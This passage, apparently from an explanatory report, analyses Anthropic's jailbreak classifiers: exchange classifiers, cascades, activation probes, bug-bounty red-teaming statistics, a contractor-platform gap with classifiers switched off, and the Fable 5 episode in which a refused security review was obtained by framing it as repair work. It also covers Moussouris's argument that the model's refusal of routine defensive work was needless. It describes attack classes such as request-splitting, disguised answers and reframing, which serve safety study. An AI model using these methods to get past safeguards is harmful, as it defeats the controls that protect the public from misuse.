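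The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the group with the jailbreak and the group with internet search, but with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also held up the jailbreak group at first. Anthropic gave the group a third day to compensate, but the disruption may still have affected its work. The trial is good evidence that this jailbreak was much less useful than an unguarded model, though Anthropic warns against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

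### The exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It first classifies the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. Once Claude starts to answer, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. The system stores the results of its first pass through the prompt and reuses them, so it doesn't have to process a long prompt again for every batch.

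The researchers found that their standard input classifier, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, worked well as an exchange classifier when they also gave it the answer, so they did not need a new kind of training. They could have kept an output classifier as an extra layer but chose the simpler design for the test.

The researchers expected the exchange classifier to help against both classes of attack. A request that the user has broken into pieces often becomes recognisable when Claude starts to reassemble it, because the result looks like the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block. A classifier can also recognise a disguised answer more easily when its input includes the instructions for the disguise. The attacker now has to find a disguise that Claude can follow but that a second language model, given the same text, fails to interpret.

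| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions at half detail | 4 | 1 |
| Self-reported discovery time for those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
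| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost of the classifiers | 100% | 150% |

Red-teamers thus found high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier less than half as often per query. This is more impressive because the exchange classifier also refused a smaller share of requests in the first week after each system went into production. Anthropic's 2026 blog post describes the result as a cut of more than half in successful jailbreaking attempts, but the figures count only high-risk vulnerabilities. They exclude attempts that answered one or two questions.

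By themselves, these numbers are too small to be more than weak evidence of an improvement. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and the red-teamers found two. The 100 hours come from a single attack, whose inventor might have been slow or unlucky. A better reason to believe the exchange classifier is an improvement is that it has information the separate classifiers lacked, and the known attacks depended on their lacking it.

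The comparison also changed the guarded model as well as the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, since the earlier paper had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That is plausible for ordinary attacks, but the guarded model matters more in attacks that involve disguise, because it has to follow the attacker's instructions and still give a good answer. Claude Opus 4 was the more capable of the two models, which may have helped the attackers. If so, the figures understate how well the exchange classifier did. But Claude Opus 4 may also have refused more of the attacks by itself, which would have made the exchange classifier look better than it was. Testing both sets of classifiers on the same model would have removed this uncertainty.

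The 50% increase in computation is relative to the older pair of classifiers, not the whole service. If that pair had added 20% to the computation needed to run Claude, for example, the exchange classifier would have added 30%. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the increase to using a Haiku-sized model to check Claude's answers, which a smaller model had done before.

### Did the February demo lead to the redesign?

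The demo may have influenced the design of the exchange classifier. Participants had disguised answers to get past the output classifier, a tactic the exchange classifier makes harder, and Anthropic had planned to use the demo's data to improve its system.

Anthropic does not make this connection in any of its accounts, however. Cunningham and colleagues say they discovered the two attack classes through "additional testing" and do not name the demo. In the accompanying blog post, Anthropic mentions a bounty, apparently the February demo, in which someone found one universal jailbreak, but then says it discovered the two classes through further adversarial testing. Anthropic also knew before the demo opened that an output classifier can miss a coded answer, since Sharma and colleagues had already tried to guard against this.

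There is better evidence for another origin, in tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on 12 September, describes the tests, and UK AISI confirmed the collaboration in its own announcement. The testers developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's usual methods did not detect them. Anthropic says it decided to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards against the whole class of attacks rather than patch this one. The testers also found universal jailbreaks that broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces within a wider context, which closely matches the later description of reconstruction attacks.

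These testers had advantages that the public lacked in February. Anthropic gave them versions of its models with and without safeguards, documents on the architecture and known vulnerabilities, and the classifiers' scores. With the scores, they could see whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success, even when the classifiers still blocked it. They could also work on an attack for longer than a week and discuss it with Anthropic's engineers, at times daily.

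The September post does not mention the exchange classifier by name, so this connection is also an inference. It takes less guesswork than the connection to the demo, because Anthropic says the government testers' jailbreak caused a redesign, and the attacks it describes are the kind the exchange classifier was built to stop. The demo may still have contributed by showing that members of the public could exploit the same weakness within a week.

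## Cheaper classifiers and the rounds that tested them

The exchange classifier made disguised attacks harder, but it needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by putting a small screening model in front of the large classifier. They later replaced the screening model with a simple calculation on numbers Claude already produces as it writes. The final system needed about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation, and they report that it was also the most robust of the four they tested. The reduction in computation is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness consists of a handful of successful attacks.

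### A small classifier in front of a large one

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a large classifier uses most of its computation on conversations that a weaker model could have cleared. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade of two exchange classifiers to guard Claude Opus 4. The first, made from an internal Anthropic model, screens every exchange and passes any it flags to the second, which alone can trigger a refusal. They fine-tuned the second classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, and it takes about three times as much compute to run as the first.

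A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user, so the researchers could set that stage's threshold very low. They chose one that flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data. It also sent about 10% of ordinary traffic to the second stage. The cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic, or about 360 requests in a million.

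If the second classifier uses one unit of computation per exchange, screening uses a third of a unit and the second check adds a tenth on average, for a total of 0.43. The screening model accounts for about 77% of this. The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the original exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the updated second classifier, which by itself needed a third as much computation as its predecessor.

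A cascade also lets an attack through if either stage misses it, because the stronger classifier never checks an exchange that the weaker one has cleared. This didn't appear to do much harm in the bounty. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as with the exchange classifier, and took 33 hours on average to find each one. No attack got answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether any attack got all eight answers with half that detail, the standard they use for the other systems.

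Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore underestimate what the strongest attackers can do. The commentator thezvi drew a similar conclusion in *Anthropic Risk Report*, from a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. On thezvi's reading, UK AISI finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources, but is probably still far from the limit of what is possible.

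### A probe on Claude's own activations

The screening model was now the main expense. Its replacement uses activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes in each of its layers as it processes a token. These numbers carry information about the text so far, and Claude has to compute them anyway to write its answer. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes them as its input:

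zₜ = c · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

aₜ is the list of activations at token t, c is a list of learned coefficients and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its coefficient, sums the results and adds b. The total, zₜ, is called a logit and is positive when harm is more likely than not. The second line converts zₜ into a probability: a logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and −4 means about 2%.

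Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They calculate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The basic probe has two problems. The first is that a single token with an unusually high score can block a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore replace each logit with its average over the last 16 tokens:

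sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. The token at 8 alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all sixteen is −3.25, which gives less than 4%. If the answer turns harmful and each new token has a logit of 4 instead of −4, the average becomes positive at the ninth harmful token, so smoothing delays detection by a few words.

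In use, the system instead keeps an exponential moving average, a single number that it updates with each new logit, so it doesn't have to store the last 16.

The other problem is the one described earlier, that an ordinary loss pushes the estimate for a harmless opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss:

loss = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, pₜ)

wₜ = e^(sₜ/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ)

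BCE is the same binary cross-entropy as before, y is the label, and pₜ is now the probability calculated from the smoothed logit sₜ. The sum in the second line runs over all the smoothed logits in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. This way of turning scores into weights is called a softmax. The constant τ controls how uneven the weights are. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, and a very large one weights all tokens almost equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

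The table shows the effect on the two invented answers from the explanation of streaming, with their scores read as if they came from a smoothed probe.

| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 4 | Piece 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer: score | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Harmful answer: weight | 1% | 2% | 10% | 49% | 38% |
| Harmless answer: score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
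| Harmless answer: weight | 3% | 8% | 64% | 19% | 6% |

In the harmful answer, the weights reduce the first two pieces' share of the loss from about 72% under the ordinary loss to about 14%, so training puts little pressure on the probe to flag a harmless opening. In the harmless answer, the spike at the third piece accounts for almost 90% of the loss. A harmful answer that the probe scores as harmless throughout still produces a large loss, because the weights always add up to the same total.

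The researchers trained a probe of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the share of successful attacks, and using both lowered it the most. The combination also outperformed the running-maximum losses that Sharma and colleagues had used for the earlier output classifier. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results, as did using activations from only some of Claude's layers. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, which was better than the small screening model and almost as good as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5.

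This test somewhat favoured the probe. As with the replayed bounty prompts, the red-teamers had written their attacks against other defences. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so using it alone would have inconvenienced scientists.

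### The final system

Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Averaging two separate classifiers helped much less. Averaging works best when the classifiers make different mistakes, and the probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of the same attacks differed more than those of the two separate classifiers.

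The probe seems to pick up signals that the separate classifiers miss. One plausible reason is that to answer a disguised request, Claude has to work out what it means, which may leave traces in its activations. A separate, smaller model might fail to interpret the request.

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system runs the Haiku classifier as well and combines the two logits:

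final score = 0.55 · (probe's logit) + 0.45 · (classifier's logit)

For example, a biologist's harmless question might get a 2 from the probe and a −4 from the classifier. The combined score is −0.7, or a 33% probability of harm, compared with 88% from the probe alone. The second stage can therefore correct some of the probe's false alarms about science.

Anthropic measured the system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, running the classifiers on real traffic to see what they would do. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with the earlier ones and shows computation relative to the separate input and output classifiers.

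| System | Guarded model | Relative computation | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

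Running the updated Haiku classifier on all traffic would take about 50 units of computation on this scale, a third of the exchange classifier's 150. Running it on 5.5% of traffic would take about 2.75, which accounts for most of the final system's 3.5. If the separate classifiers had added 20% to the computation needed to run Claude, the final system would add 0.7%.

However, it would refuse about 500 out of a million requests, compared with 360 for the cascade. The systems handled different traffic at different times, so small differences in this column mean little.

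Anthropic has since also reused Claude's computation in another safeguard. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a short instruction after each reply to have Claude assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment takes little extra computation because the system has already stored Claude's processing of the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. That rate would be far too high for blocking, but the assessments are for finding misuse after Claude has answered.

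### New rules for the bounty

Anthropic changed the bounty for the rounds on the cascade and the final system. It raised the maximum payment to $35,000, and paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. It also multiplied the payment by 1.05 for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. If these bonuses compound, eight such answers would raise a payment by about 48%. The paper doesn't specify whether the bonus counts towards the maximum.

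The bonus addresses a problem with the 2024 round, in which participants gained nothing by improving an answer once it had passed at half detail. The incentive is still small, since a red-teamer with a passing answer earns only 5% more for adding 50% more detail.

Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the previous questions with their rubrics. Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the submissions, because participants could see what the graders wanted. But someone who knows how a rubric works can also aim for points instead of useful information, as many participants seem to have done in 2024. Having participants practise on old questions reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

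Some changes were administrative. Participants got access through a special version of the model that did not use up credits, which gave people less reason to join the programme for free use of Claude. They also had to document how they developed each attack and estimate how long it took.

### Was the final system the hardest to break?

Cunningham and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They describe the final system as the most robust they evaluated, citing the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, the longest minimum time needed to find one and the absence of a universal jailbreak.

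The rate rests on a single vulnerability. At the rate of the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur, gives the probability of finding one or none if the final system was in fact no better:

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

So a result this good would occur by luck about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the older rate as exact, although it comes from only 13 vulnerabilities. Allowing for uncertainty in both counts raises the probability to about 15%.

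The comparison with the cascade is even weaker, and gives almost no reason to think that the final system was harder to break. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. For that chance to fall to 5%, red-teamers would have had to send about 540,000 queries and still find only one vulnerability.

The next table gives each system's rate with a 95% Poisson interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count.

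| System | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, and the final system's runs from almost zero to well above the rate observed for the separate classifiers.

Pooling the three newer systems, which together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives a somewhat clearer result. If their underlying rate were the same as the separate classifiers', a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would happen about 4.5% of the time. This is modest evidence that judging the answer in the context of the prompt made the defence stronger, but it doesn't show which of the three newer systems is best.

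Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because queries are not independent trials. A red-teamer may send thousands while refining one idea. Someone who finds one weakness may also report several attacks that exploit it, so the 13 vulnerabilities may come from fewer than 13 separate discoveries. The number of capable people in a round probably matters more than the number of queries, but the paper does not report how many there were.

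The number of queries also depends on how people work. The final round averaged about 114 queries an hour. If participants in one round used more scripts than those in another, they could add many queries without much more skill, which would make the defence look stronger than it was.

The counting method may favour some systems, because it leaves out queries from people whom the classifiers rarely refused. A more permissive system refuses fewer requests, so the count may leave out more of its genuine red-teamers, which would make its vulnerability rate look higher.

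The changes to the bounty could have skewed the comparison in either direction. Better practice material and higher payments should have helped attackers in the last two rounds. Lower payments for partial success may have led some people to abandon attacks that got six or seven questions answered, though such attacks count as high-risk vulnerabilities. The guarded model and half of the questions also changed.

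The evidence on discovery times is no stronger. The red-teamer who found the final system's only high-risk vulnerability estimated that it took 30 hours, the longest minimum discovery time for any system. But the minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single one, even if all the attacks are equally hard to find. The 30 hours were also slightly less than the cascade's average of 33. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that measures like this depend heavily on the amount of red-teaming.

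Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system, even when answers needed only half the detail to count. Red-teamers had found four attacks that met this standard against the separate classifiers. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 such attacks on average, and none about 32% of the time.

The researchers estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system, compared with a mean estimate of 4,720 hours for the 2024 bounty. The totals are only roughly comparable because the newer estimate used the same log-based method but with five-minute windows. Still, people probably put less effort into attacking the final system than they put into attacking the prototype.

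### Failures outside the classifier

Cunningham and colleagues also report that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during development and red-teaming, but they don't describe the bugs or say how many there were. They conclude that developers need to test the complete service, the same conclusion Sharma and colleagues drew after the 128-token fault of 2024.

The gap on the contractors' feedback platforms was a much larger failure of this kind. Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026 in its *Risk Report*. According to The Next Web, the biological-weapons classifiers were off on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges.

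The cause was a software flag meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Nobody reviewed those conversations at the time because the system kept no record that it should have flagged them. During these eleven months, thousands of contractors could talk to Claude without a biological classifier. Most or all of the bounty work on the three newer systems took place in the same period, with red-teamers spending dozens of hours on a single attack.

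Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. The Next Web reports that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers, and that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that people then read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

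This is reassuring, but it depends on how well the search worked. Claude Sonnet 5 was prompted for the task, not specially trained, and the earlier prompted classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested had missed more attacks than small fine-tuned ones. Sonnet 5 is a much newer model, so it may have done better. According to The Next Web, the search covered the human turns, where a disguised harmful request might be hard to recognise, but contractors who faced no classifier had less reason to disguise their requests.

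Anthropic also relies on its assumption that serious misuse takes weeks of repeated conversations, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That assumption is less reassuring for the contractors than for ordinary users. Talking to Claude was their job, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations, so a long series of sessions would not have looked unusual.

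Clubic reports that Anthropic concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. thezvi considers this the right thing to worry about, and adds that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that the person had bypassed them without needing a jailbreak.

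## The 2026 bounty for cyber jailbreaks

All the earlier bounties concerned weapons of mass destruction and reserved the top payment for a universal jailbreak. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a bounty for jailbreaks that help with hacking and published a scale on which a jailbreak can rank as serious without being universal. Shortly before, the US government had forced an Anthropic model off the market over a bypass that the company considered minor.

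### Three days on the market

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers meant to block the use of its most dangerous hacking skills.

Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to do security work it had refused. They gave it code containing flaws, some publicly catalogued and some planted for the test. The model declined to review the code for security problems, but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as repair work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model identified a number of flaws this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

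Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that the finding reached the White House partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On 12 June the government placed export controls on both models. Under US rules, giving a controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if it happens inside the country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

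### Was it a jailbreak?

The administration reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too (CyberScoop). An attacker could also use the bypass to learn where a program is weak by asking for repairs, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for her company, Luta Security, she argues that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. A model that helps with this has not had its guardrails bypassed, in her view, and she thinks any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at defence.

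About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding flaws. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the other signatories probably relied on her description and on what they knew of similar models. Kahn recounts an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", might have contributed to the controls.

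Anthropic took a position between the two, calling the technique a jailbreak but a minor one that gave access only to routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of what the technique might have done with harder code, because the flaws were already known or planted, and weaker models could find them. Someone would have to try the technique on code with flaws that only a model of Fable 5's class can find to learn whether it would make Fable 5 reveal them. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no such unique abilities, but doesn't describe a test like this.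 The government's critics pointed out that nobody had demonstrated the danger it feared.

Whether to call the technique a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards were supposed to stop. The researchers got around a refusal, since Fable 5 refused one wording and accepted another that led to much the same information. But Moussouris argues that the model had no good reason to refuse.

### Why hacking is harder to divide than chemistry

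The chemical-weapons classifiers could separate harmful requests from legitimate ones mostly by subject, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need for instructions on producing a chemical weapon. In cybersecurity, the harmful request and the legitimate one may be identical. A company's own staff and a thief can both ask a model to find the weak points in the same program. They differ in who they are and whether the program's owner has agreed, and a classifier can't reliably detect either from the text.

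Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to vetted users |
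| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, with some false alarms |

Even the first class contains some legitimate work. Defenders regularly practise evading detection, for example, but Anthropic prohibits it because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do.

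The boundary between the two middle classes is harder still for a classifier to apply, because it depends on what other models can do. The same request could be high-risk in June and low-risk in December if a competitor releases a better model in between. The boundary also depends on the flaw, which may be unknown until the model finds it.

Because of the uncertainty, Anthropic has its classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique got requests in the margin past the classifiers, but not dangerous ones.

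A wide margin burdens users. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that on one benchmark, FrontierBench, classifiers triggered in 42% of cases with Fable 5 but only 5% with the later Claude Opus 5, while measures of robustness changed little. Some of Fable 5's margin may therefore have added little protection, although the two models have different abilities and a benchmark can't replace testing by determined attackers.

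Anthropic can also supply the missing context by checking who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated on 6 October, describes three levels of access with looser safeguards on some Claude models. The first is for defensive work, and individuals can get it by passing an identity check. The second covers penetration testing and exploit development, and is only for organisations that show evidence of such work and have certain security controls. The third is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic still prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and some other uses at every level.

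### The claim of over 99%

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give some information, but Anthropic considers it too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

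The 99% figure covers one known technique. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials or say how far it varied the wording, so the result, like those from the replayed bounty prompts, is weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against attackers who adapt. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security practitioners, credits CAISI with independently verifying the 99%. Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

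Moussouris had predicted that a fix would harm defenders, and to some extent it did. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. The added protection may also be small in this case, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, though its own safeguards might still block them.

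### How the severity scale works

Anthropic argued that the episode showed the need for a common way to judge jailbreaks. Software companies already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

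A report gets points for four factors. One is capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the model also produces many wrong results that an expert has to sort out. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment, and the report is rated CJS-0.

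Anthropic illustrates this factor with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have helped attackers a lot. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

The second factor, breadth, is closest to universality. It depends on how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works for. A technique that finds only a single flaw scores zero for breadth, but the assessment continues.

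Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Techniques score high if they work on the first or second try and low if they need many retries and skilled prompting. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets full points, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, may get none.

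Anthropic adds up the points to get a provisional level, which it can raise but never lower. It might raise the level if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely deployed software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the technique becomes much more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

### An invented report

Suppose a researcher spends three months developing a jailbreak that makes a guarded model look for one type of flaw in the login pages of online shops. She has told only Anthropic about the jailbreak.

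| Factor | What she reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools miss most of these flaws, but half of the model's findings are wrong and an expert must check them | Above zero, well below 4 |
| Breadth | Works on many shops, but for one type of flaw | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes about twenty skilled attempts per shop | Low |
| Discoverability | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Zero |

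The total would be low. If free scanners could find the same flaws, capability gain would drop to zero and the report would be rated CJS-0. If someone posted her method on a forum, discoverability would rise to full points, even though the model and the method hadn't changed. If one of the flaws were in login software that thousands of shops share, Anthropic could raise the level because of that result alone.

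### How this differs from the all-questions test

Under the all-questions rule of 2024 and 2025, the researcher above would have received little for her three months of work. That rule makes less sense for hacking than for weapons projects, because an attacker who already has the other skills may need only one unknown flaw. Willison's 2025 objection about partial jailbreaks is therefore stronger here, and breadth is only one of four factors. For biological weapons, Anthropic was still asking for universal jailbreaks in March 2026.

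The standard of comparison also changed. The earlier rubrics were drawn from an unguarded model's answers, so they could give points for facts found in any textbook. Measuring capability gain excludes such facts because attackers already have them, but it makes results harder to compare over time. A classifier that let through the same jailbreaks every year would appear to improve as outside tools caught up with the model it guards.

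A relative baseline can also hide a shared problem. If several companies released equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one might score zero because the others offered the same help, even though attackers as a group had gained a good deal.

By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon finding that led to its model's withdrawal would score at or near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic thus has an interest in a scale that rates the finding so low, although Amazon helped draft the scale. Resilient Cyber objects to AI companies maintaining the scale for their own products and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. It also notes that the four factors leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers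 than in a customer-service chatbot.

### The bounty and its results

Anthropic announced the bounty on 30 June, and researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. It is separate from Anthropic's ordinary security bounty, public since May 2026, which covers faults in the company's systems and excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's two posts about the severity scale don't list a reward for any level, though the company does advertise the maximum reward for its biological bounty.

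For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, the company has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

By early October 2026, Anthropic did not appear to have published the number of reports or their ratings. In a September statement about the next version, Fable 5.1, it said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which is the closest it came to reporting a result. This doesn't rule out jailbreaks rated high, the level below. Anthropic also said that the updated safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Because the stricter classifier arrived in July, after the launch, that comparison doesn't show how much the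 safeguards improved on the July version. Anthropic did not say whether any of the changes came from bounty reports.

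## What the contrast between the two rounds shows

Invited red-teamers worked on the 2024 bounty for two months without finding a universal jailbreak, while participants in the 2025 public challenge found one in a week. Anthropic changed almost every condition between the rounds, so the results alone can't show why the outcomes differed.

| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 demo |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Prototype, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not specified; probably the rebuilt version, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku |
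| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | Not published; the rebuilt version added 0.38 points |
| Domain | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten | Eight, in a fixed order |
| Entry | By invitation; 183 active | Open to anyone; 339 passed question 1 |
| Feedback | Usually one retry per report | Instant grades and repeated attempts |
| Pass mark (share of the helpful-only average) | 50% | 42% to 91%, depending on the question |
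| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report | None for the first two days, then $10,000 and $20,000 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 for the 339; at least 10,000 for all users |
| Result | No report answered all ten | Four entrants answered all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |

### Why the demo might have been easier to beat

The best-supported explanation is that the demo's classifiers were more permissive. A classifier that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic will also stop many attacks that a more selective one lets through. In the later campaign against separate input and output classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues again used bounty participants, CBRN questions and a half-detail pass mark, but their classifiers were much more permissive, and four attacks got answers to every question. So a permissive system can be broken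 without open participation or questions from a narrow domain. The comparison is imperfect because that campaign also had eight questions instead of ten, higher prizes and a newer guarded model.
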